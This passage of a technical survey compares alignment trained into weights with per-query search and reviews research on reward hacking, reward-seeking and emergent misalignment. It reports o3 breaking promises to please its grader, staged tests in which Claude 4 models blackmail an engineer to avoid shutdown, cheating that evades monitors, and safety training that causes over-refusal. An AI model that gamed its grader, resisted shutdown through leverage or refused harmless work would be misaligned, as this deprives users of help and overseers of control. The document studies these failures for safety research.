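As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary exponential, and at α = 2 it is linear. For z = 4, the weight is 55 at α = 1, 9 at α = 1.5 and 5 at α = 2. Hsu and colleagues report that adapting the rule worked better than using a fixed one in mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human-preference tests, with a range of reference and reward models.

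Only a system that scores each prompt's candidate answers can make this adjustment, since a fine-tuned policy has no scores to inspect when it answers. But κ describes only the reward model's scores, not whether they are correct. A heavy tail could mean that the reward model readily gives bad answers high scores, or that the prompt is easy and most answers to it are good.

### Training against a flawed grader

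In training, an error in the reward changes the weights and can affect behavior that the reward never mentioned. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s(x,y) measure how strongly a response shows some trait, such as flattery, and let ω(x,y) be the factor by which one training step multiplies the response's probability. The average level of the trait, T, then changes by

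ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

If 20% of responses flatter the user and a training step makes each of those 1.5 times as likely, flattery rises to 30% and the covariance is 0.1. The formula doesn't require flattery to cause the higher reward. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in responses that training reinforces, but it cannot spread if no response shows it.

To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test.

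The bad habit spread in that experiment even though the reward was accurate, because following the suggestion was often rewarded. The same equation applies to best-of-n, with ω as the factor by which selection changes each response's probability, so selection can also favor an unwanted trait that correlates with reward. But selection with an accurate correctness check would reject a wrong suggestion when one appeared and would leave no habit in the weights for the next query.

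### Do trained policies pursue reward?

A fine-tuned policy can learn to predict what a grader will score highly and act on that prediction, even though it doesn't use the reward model when it answers. So we can't conclude that it doesn't pursue reward just because it runs without the reward model. Millidge's case for the safety of amortized optimizers rests on a similar inference.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tests for reward-seeking, defined as how much a model's beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. Ordinary tests can't detect this, because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well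 either, since a capable model may recognize the test.

The researchers changed the model's beliefs instead, by fine-tuning it on invented memos, articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other copy's documents, the reverse is true. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The experiment used models from an early and a late stage of a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

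| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late stage. In 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues used preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The later models again sided more with the grader when its preference conflicted with that of users, leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little over training.

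To check the method, they applied it to models trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified that party each time. They also examined a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The evidence comes mainly from coding tasks and from models that no one released in this form, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The documents may also have favored one party in a way the researchers missed. Even so, the results count against any general claim that trained policies do not pursue reward. They are weaker evidence about networks that answer in a single pass, because o3 writes out its reasoning first. In a model like o3, training can put a tendency to seek the grader's approval into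 the weights, and the model can then use its reasoning on each query to work out how to get that approval. Højmark and colleagues also grant that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all, so reward-seeking is only one possible outcome of training.

Training a model in more environments can favor trying to please the grader over learning tricks that work in only one environment. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that it produces behavior that gets the pattern reinforced. Trying to please the grader can earn reward in any environment, while a trick for one kind of coding problem works only there. Suppose a developer has compute for 10,000 training episodes. If the developer splits them evenly across 10 environments, each local trick has 1,000 chances to be reinforced.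 With 100 environments, each trick has only 100 chances, while trying to please the grader can still be reinforced in all 10,000 episodes.

*Physics of RL* found this effect in a toy mathematical model, where enough variety in training let reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start. Arguments like these have mostly been qualitative, so Teun van der Weij and colleagues later developed a framework to test them by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

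If the toy model's result holds for real training, using more varied training to narrow the amortization gap has a drawback when the grader is flawed. Such training should help one network serve more kinds of prompt, and a policy that works out what the grader rewards in each case may come close to π* even on unusual prompts. The same skill gives the policy a general way to find the grader's flaws.

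### Lowering n or retraining

An operator who finds that a reward model overrates invented studies can immediately cut n from 256 to 16. In the supplement example, this reduces the share of bad answers from 23% to 1.6% and raises the share of accurate answers from 77% to 80%. The operator can also turn the search off by setting n to 1, or replace the reward model. None of these changes affects the language model's weights.

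They work less well if the policy that generates the candidates has learned to exploit the reward model. If training has raised the probability of invented studies from 0.1% to 5%, best-of-16 returns them 56% of the time, and even a single draw returns them 5% of the time. Such a policy needs to be retrained or replaced.

Retraining starts with a better reward, which may take several attempts. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. With their first two rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, which was harder to exploit. They also had to include harmless models in training to keep false alarms rare.

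Penalizing cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026), Hu, Ward and colleagues confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This could also prevent cheating that the monitor did not detect, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

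Reward-seeking may be even harder to remove. A policy that correctly predicts what the new grader will reward scores as well as one with the intended values, so retraining doesn't penalize it. Højmark and colleagues warn that retraining may only teach the model what this grader rewards in the situations used for retraining.

A developer who distils best-of-n into the weights also fixes the strength of the search in advance. The developer can save the model after each round of a method like J-BOND and later return to a weaker version. But going back a round weakens the search on every prompt, including those where the reward model was right. An operator running best-of-n can instead choose a different n for each query.

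## Behaviour on prompts unlike the training data

Every deployed model eventually receives prompts that its developers did not anticipate. If the values are in the weights, the policy has to generalize from its training to these prompts. If the system searches at each query, a judge has to score the candidate answers. The judge may be a reward model or a language model instructed to grade, and the search helps only to the extent that its scores are accurate on unfamiliar prompts.

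### Why a judge may be easier to train

Checking a completed Sudoku takes 27 simple tests, one for each row, column and box, but completing the puzzle can take a long search. In alignment, the generation-verification argument is that where good answers are easier to recognize than to write, a network should need fewer human judgments to learn to recognize them than to learn to write them.

Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use this argument to explain why RLHF usually works better than DPO in practice. RLHF's reward model learns from the same human comparisons that DPO uses directly, so it can't add information about what people prefer. The paper proves that both methods produce the same policy if optimization is perfect and the policy and reward networks can express the same set of rewards.

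The policy has more to learn than the reward model. To match π*, it must multiply the reference policy's probability for each token by W(prefix + next token)/W(prefix), the ratio in the earlier formula, which depends on how the response might end. Over a whole response, these ratios multiply to exp(r/β)/Z(x), so the policy and the reward model contain the same information about finished responses. But the reward model only has to produce the final score, while the policy has to get the ratio right at every token, which for a 500-token response means making 500 predictions about how the rest will turn out.

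In standard learning theory, the number of examples a learner needs to find a good rule grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. A learner with 2^10 candidates needs roughly a tenth as many examples as one with 2^100. This gives neither the policy nor the reward model an advantage when they are networks of the same size, because they have equally many candidates. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that large networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, as many earlier experiments suggest.

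Their own experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same human comparisons. In the two-stage version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the top and bottom ones. The one-stage version ran DPO on the human comparisons with the same settings. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy's summary to one written by a person.

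| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on human comparisons, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| DPO on the reward model's rankings | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on human comparisons, then on the reward model's rankings | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The reward model improved a policy that had already trained on all of the reward model's data. Extra training steps don't explain the improvement, since the two-pass run took as many steps as the run in the last row. Extra prompts don't explain it either, since nearly tripling the number of posts in the second stage raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%.

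If the generation-verification argument is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In the first, summaries were two words long, so a policy hardly had to plan ahead, and the second stage raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden human summary. Applying this measure requires knowing the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. The second stage lowered the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

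A second possible explanation for the ROUGE-L result is that the reward model had no access to the hidden summaries, so it may have learned very little about the score. An inaccurate reward model wouldn't help on any task. In a more direct test, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among up to 25 summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no discernible improvement. Judging does seem to need a smaller network than writing, at least for summaries.

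All this supports training a judge, but it doesn't show whether to use the judge to train the policy or to check answers at run time, because every policy in the table answered without one. The argument therefore favors RLHF over DPO at least as much as it favors best-of-n over RLHF.

### The reward inside a DPO-trained policy

In DPO, any policy implies a reward, β·log(π/π_ref), which can be used to score responses. Swamy and colleagues compared this implied reward with an ordinary reward model on the same choices. They also tested a third method, which scores a response by the policy's log-probability, without a reference policy. The figures give the likelihood that each method assigned to human choices it had not been trained on. Random guessing would score 0.5.

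| Judge | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Policy's log-probability | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO's implied reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Likelihood depends on a judge's confidence as well as on whether it ranks responses correctly, so part of DPO's deficit may come from the scale of its scores. Best-of-n uses only the ranking. The judges selected among summaries written by the fine-tuned and DPO-trained policies, which were unlike those in the human comparisons. Once n was large enough, the judges performed in the same order as before. The separate reward model did best even on summaries from the DPO policy.

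Earlier, Lin and colleagues (2024) also found that DPO's implied reward generalizes less well than a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues point out that this comparison changed two things at once, since DPO uses a reference policy and also builds its score token by token. The middle row of the table separates their effects. Most of the loss came with the reference policy, and a smaller part from scoring token by token.

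These tests varied the responses much more than the prompts. All the posts came from the same collection, so the results don't show how either kind of judge would handle a very different prompt, such as a request to run a company's email account. Swamy and colleagues doubt that either kind generalizes especially well, because policies exploit reward models so readily.

### The judge is a trained network too

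A reward model applies the same weights to every prompt, but its developers trained it on a limited range of prompts. Aligning at each query therefore moves the generalization problem from the policy to the reward model, and both may fail on the same prompts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic selected examples of an AI agent behaving well when it had a chance to act unethically. Selecting them with the reward model from Claude's own training worked worse than selecting them with a prompted language model. The researchers believe this reward model, much like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in that setting.

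The harm a bad judge does depends on how it fails. Suppose a model behaves badly in 22% of its responses to an unfamiliar prompt, and the system uses best-of-4. A judge that always scores good responses above bad ones reduces the figure to 0.2%. If the scores are noise, the figure stays at 22% and the extra compute is wasted. If the judge always scores bad responses higher, the figure rises to 63%.

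A developer can make shared failures less likely by building the judge from a different model or by giving it the relevant rule along with the response. But a judge that reads only text may miss problems that the text doesn't show. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on monitors that read a model's internal activations instead, though these monitors will also encounter activations unlike those they were trained on.

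### How deep safety training went

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared safety-trained chat models with their untuned versions to find where in a response the training had changed the model's predictions. It calculated the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in fixed harmful answers. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

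Optimal training would produce some of this. Once a response has begun with a refusal, the reference policy usually continues it as a refusal, so π* differs little from it after that point. But partway through a harmful answer, π* would often stop complying. Training on the policy's own responses rarely corrects it there, because a policy that has learned to refuse at the start seldom gets that far. A half-finished harmful answer is therefore unlike the training data even when the prompt is familiar.

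Qi and colleagues also trained on examples in which a response starts badly and then recovers, which extended alignment's effect to later tokens. Deliberative alignment, introduced later in 2024, has the model reason before it answers, so the decision whether to comply no longer depends on the first few words of the answer. A judge that scores complete responses avoids this weakness because it can reject a response however it begins.

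### What carried over in Claude's training

In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat, but in the tests the model worked as an agent, reading emails and using tools. They argue that where safety training had no examples, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction.

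The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets to find out what would close the gap. They averaged its rate of misbehavior over three kinds of staged temptation: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
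| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces a dilemma and Claude only discusses it, whereas in the test Claude itself has to act. Training on the advice data still matched the best result from training on scenarios like the test, with a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behavior in a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the test improved results on the test but did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits, much as Cremer and colleagues' larger encoder fitted its training images better than new ones.

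Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods.

The advice format does not account for all of the improvement. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to fit. Without this rewriting step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely lower than with no training at all. The researchers produced the reasoned responses in the third row using extra instructions that they removed before training, a form of context distillation.

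Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories targeted the test scenarios, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through reinforcement learning. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training, although the tasks never required a tool. Behavior on the agent tests then improved faster, by a small but significant margin.

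Some results suggest that the values did not carry over to every situation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers to questions about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. The researchers add that they used mainly small and mid-sized models, and that a rate of 0% on their tests does not rule out harmful actions in untested situations.

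### Why good examples are not enough

A set of good answers rarely determines the values behind them. An assistant that declines to recommend a stock may be protecting its developer from lawsuits or being honest about what nobody can know. Both motives fit the example, but they lead to different answers when a user asks whether the developer's own product is safe. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of the model's values before alignment fine-tuning. They showed that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

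In *Training for Alignment*, the economists Gao and Wolitzky (2026) use a formal model to study how training in some situations affects behaviour in others. A principal trains an agent in some situations, and the agent adopts a new bias that balances its losses under the old bias and the new one. It then acts on the new bias wherever it has had no training. For example, suppose an assistant flatters by 4 units in every situation, the developer can train it in half of them, and its new bias settles halfway between 4 and the level the developer prescribes. Prescribing zero leaves 2 units of flattery in the untrained half, for an average squared error of 2 across all situations. Prescribing slight bluntness, at −0.8, leaves 1.6 units in the untrained half and lowers the average squared error to 1.6.

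Over-correction therefore helps when training carries over in a known way. If the agent could have any pattern of biases across situations, Gao and Wolitzky find that the principal gains nothing from carry-over and does best to train each situation on its own merits. With a more pessimistic objective, under-correction or even no training can be best. A developer who doesn't know how a network's training will generalize is in a similar position, and can't assume that a correction in one setting will help in another.

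*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents searched for training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents optimized directly for several safety benchmarks at once, and their best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, in which test-like training failed. One reason may be that improving several benchmarks requires a broader method than improving one kind of staged scenario. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real misconduct.

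OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, improved scores on a wide range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with about 51,000 sampled responses. The trained model improved in subject areas it had not trained on and was more robust to prompts that asked it to play a hostile character. The same method had much weaker effects on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

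In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts, both from Anthropic, are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that worked best after many attempts, and their first attempt generalized poorly. Models also do a wider range of things now than they did then, and the incidents Lindsey says the team now investigates include Claude's cyber exploits against real people and systems.

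## Side effects, durability and revision of trained-in values

The weights that hold a model's values also hold its knowledge, its skills and the range of answers it can give. Training meant to change the values can also alter the rest, and later training for another purpose can alter the values. Prompts and per-query searches don't change the weights, so removing them restores the original model.

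### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the general ability that a model loses through alignment training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* as the score on general tests before training minus the score afterwards. They trained two models on 10,000 safety examples. In the table, StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, IFEval measures how well a model follows checkable instructions, and MMLU tests academic knowledge. Higher scores are better on all three.

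| Model and training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.3 | 57.1 | 70.0 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 |
| Both in turn | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| Both, with gradient projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.5 | 57.3 | 72.0 |
| DPO | 63.6 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
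| Both in turn | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Both, with gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

Knowledge scores fell by less than three points in most runs, while instruction-following scores fell by as much as 26. Some abilities improved: for example, Llama's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 22.9 to 26.9 after both stages. DPO barely reduced Qwen's abilities, but it also improved Qwen's safety the least. Both models had already been through their developers' own alignment training, so these figures measure the side effects of one more round.

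Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to safety updates that move the weights in directions that other abilities depend on. Their remedy, gradient projection, estimates those directions from a few hundred general examples and removes them from each update. If the safety update is (3, 4) and general ability depends on the first coordinate, the method applies (0, 4). Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and over 4 hours with an older remedy, mixing general data into the training. Projection protects only the abilities that the examples represent, and only approximately. It restored Qwen's instruction following but left its MMLU score lower than ordinary training did.

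Researchers disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable sacrifice and cites an experiment in which safer versions of a reasoning model lost more ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence justifies measuring safety and usefulness together but not assuming a loss. The table supports the second view, since the tax varied widely between methods that used the same safety dataset.

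The measured tax also depends on the test. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA avoids the tax on tests of mathematics, science and coding. When Sun and colleagues used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning, Qwen lost only 1.4 points on GPQA but 13 on IFEval, so LoRA may protect reasoning but still harm instruction following.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), small amounts of safety data improve refusals with little loss of ability, but excessive or badly calibrated training causes this over-refusal. A run-time filter can make the same mistake, and it adds delay. But an operator can switch off a filter for a task that doesn't need it, whereas side effects trained into the weights apply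 to every query.

### Less varied answers

Training can narrow a model's answers even when it reaches π* exactly. To show why, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) cancels, leaving

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, π* makes the better one 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor is about 10^43. If the scores are equal, π* keeps their original ratio at any β, so a correct answer that starts out 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer.

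*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the KL penalty only opposes the collapse that maximizing reward would cause. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity but lowers training accuracy.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of output diversity in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They drew 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the percentage of the base model's diversity that remained.

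| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think learned from reasoning written by only two other models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned weights and regained some variety by training on answers from more sources, then lost it again under DPO. RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and kept its variety, even though its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. This suggests that the two stages it skipped caused most of the narrowing. RL-Zero was also much weaker, solving 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think.

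Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, but 57% to 64% remained on mathematics. Diversity fell most on questions where people's values differ or misconceptions are common. On PRISM, which covers contested topics, Think's answers were 78% less diverse than the base model's. The measure can't show which opinions disappeared, or whether the answers still expressed several opinions in similar words.

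Narrowing also weakens methods that search at each query. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think had little room to improve. Two other versions are fairer to compare because each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one whose correct answers were twice as varied gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore the variety, so the narrowing was in the weights.

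One remedy is to change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good response and find the likeliest response z that passes it. Every good response y then gets the reward

r(z) + β·log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) )

The second term gives rarer responses just enough extra reward to cancel their lower starting probability, so π* produces all good responses equally often. In a test that rewarded a model for answering either 1 or 2, ordinary training settled on one answer in all but one run. With the new reward, many runs produced both answers about equally often. On creative questions, one version of the method raised the average number of distinct answers from 4.0 before training to 4.6, while two standard algorithms left it at 3.9 or 4.0. But a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19, as it did with the standard algorithms. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead trains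 a policy conditioned on different modes, or kinds of response.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one task can change a model's behavior on others that seem unrelated. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

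The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same flawed code also did not produce it when the user in the examples had asked for such code, perhaps for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues infer from these comparisons that the model learns from the intent the examples imply. An assistant that secretly gives its user flawed code is malicious, and training may strengthen that character in general.

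The effect can start from data that look innocuous. In another experiment, the team used context distillation on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, and some of the evil character passed to the student. Many of the sequences contained numbers such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a misaligned teacher's sequences could still make the student misaligned after filtering removed numbers with bad associations. A developer who distills a search or a prompt into weights therefore can't rely on inspecting the text to find everything the student will learn.

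In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment from narrow training spreads unevenly across questions. The model's activations on a question before that training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so developers may be able to focus their tests on the questions most likely to produce misaligned answers.

Good behavior can spread too. Claude behaved better as an agent after learning from advice about ethical dilemmas. Betley and colleagues also cite work in which a few harmless examples from an unrelated narrow task markedly reduced emergent misalignment. Steering at run time reduces misalignment less. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering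 the model towards honesty lowered it to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

### Erosion under later training

Many companies fine-tune a finished model for their own work, and this can weaken its safety training even when the new data are harmless. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the training objective affects the damage. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and four other aligned models with six objectives on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. Every run used the same LoRA settings.

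They then sent harmful requests, reworded in five ways to get around refusals, and recorded how often the model complied. They also tested for persona drift, meaning a shift towards answers typical of narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic people. The table gives results for Llama trained on GSM8K, with the attack success rate averaged over all training lengths.

| Objective | What the training does | Attacks that succeeded | Persona drift after long training |
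|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Makes the given answers more likely | 8.5% ± 1.2 | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Does the same, but adds requests for bad behavior to half the prompts | 10.1% ± 1.4 | Yes |
| DPO | Favors good answers over rejected ones | 9.1% ± 1.3 | Yes |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Adds a control label, such as safe or unsafe, to each prompt | 9.5% ± 1.4 | Some |
| ORPO | Combines supervised fine-tuning with comparisons like DPO's | 6.8% ± 1.0 | None detected |
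| KL-regularized fine-tuning | Penalizes distance from the starting model | 11.5% ± 1.6 | None detected |

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the training objective made little difference to safety up to about 50,000 tokens. Beyond that, vulnerability to attack rose fastest with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and much more slowly with ORPO and the KL penalty. At 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, the attack success rate was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

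The averages only partly support that ranking. ORPO is best on GSM8K, but supervised fine-tuning is second and the KL penalty is worst. Averaging in the short runs hides some differences that appeared later, but it doesn't explain why the order changed. On the other three subjects, all six objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping error margins. ORPO and DPO also had an advantage, because their rejected answers included unsafe ones and the other objectives had no such comparisons. The persona results are clearer, though they cover only one kind of change in character.

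Fine-tuning a model doesn't erode values in a system prompt or a separate filter the way it can erode trained-in values, because it doesn't change the prompt's text or the filter's weights. It can still make the model worse at following the prompt.

### Copies of the weights

Every copy of a model's weights includes its trained-in values. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the model's trained refusals without setting anything up. A system prompt, filter or reward model works only where an operator runs it, and an operator may leave it out by mistake, for instance when moving the model to new software. A developer who intends to release the weights therefore has a strong reason to train in the most important values, even if a search at each query would do better on the developer's own servers.

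Retraining can erode trained-in values, which reduces this advantage but does not eliminate it. A copy that nobody retrains keeps the values its developer trained into it. Even against the fine-tuned models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested, roughly nine in ten attacks failed. Copies of the weights also carry the developer's mistakes, and a developer who finds one cannot correct the copies that other people hold.

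### Changing a rule

Suppose a company wants its assistant to stop recommending individual stocks. If the rules are in a system prompt, an operator can add a sentence, and the new rule applies from the next query. With best-of-n, the operator can change the instructions of a language model that grades the candidates, or replace the reward model. These changes need testing, but the operator can undo them at once if they cause trouble.

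The developer needs new examples and another training run to change a rule in the weights. The tests afterwards must cover much more than stocks, because the run may have reduced other abilities, weakened refusals or taught the model an unintended lesson that it applies elsewhere. The model may also still follow the old rule in situations that the new examples didn't cover.

Prompting is an easy way to revise a model's values only if the model still follows the prompt. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how training a model towards one side of a value dispute affects whether it does. Their questions describe an everyday decision and offer two reasonable actions, for example one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side or the other on six value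 dimensions of this kind.

With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With further training, they stopped obeying explicit instructions to answer from the other side. A weaker KL penalty made this failure worse under both RLHF and DPO. The failure also appeared on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

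Most of the failures looked like trouble recognizing views rather than disobedience. When the researchers described a view and asked which of the two answers expressed it, the models increasingly chose the wrong one. The researchers then briefly trained Llama models that had lost nearly all of this ability on such recognition questions. Recognition and obedience both rose above 90%, and the models largely kept the default from their first training. Part of the recovery may be due to the similar wording of the questions that tested recognition and obedience.

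The experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers normally train a model on many goals at once. The loss also came later when models answered in their own words than when they took the multiple-choice test, and some models that failed that test could still argue for the other side. Even so, a developer who plans to revise values by prompt should check during training that the model can still follow prompts that go against its default behavior.

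### Users who disagree

A single set of weights trained on everyone's preferences can favor the majority's answer far more than the majority's share of the population would justify. Suppose 55% of people prefer a blunt answer and 45% a gentle one, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons scores the blunt answer higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points. With β = 1, π* gives the blunt answer 55% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. It gives that answer 88% of the time with β = 0.1 and 98% with β = 0.05.

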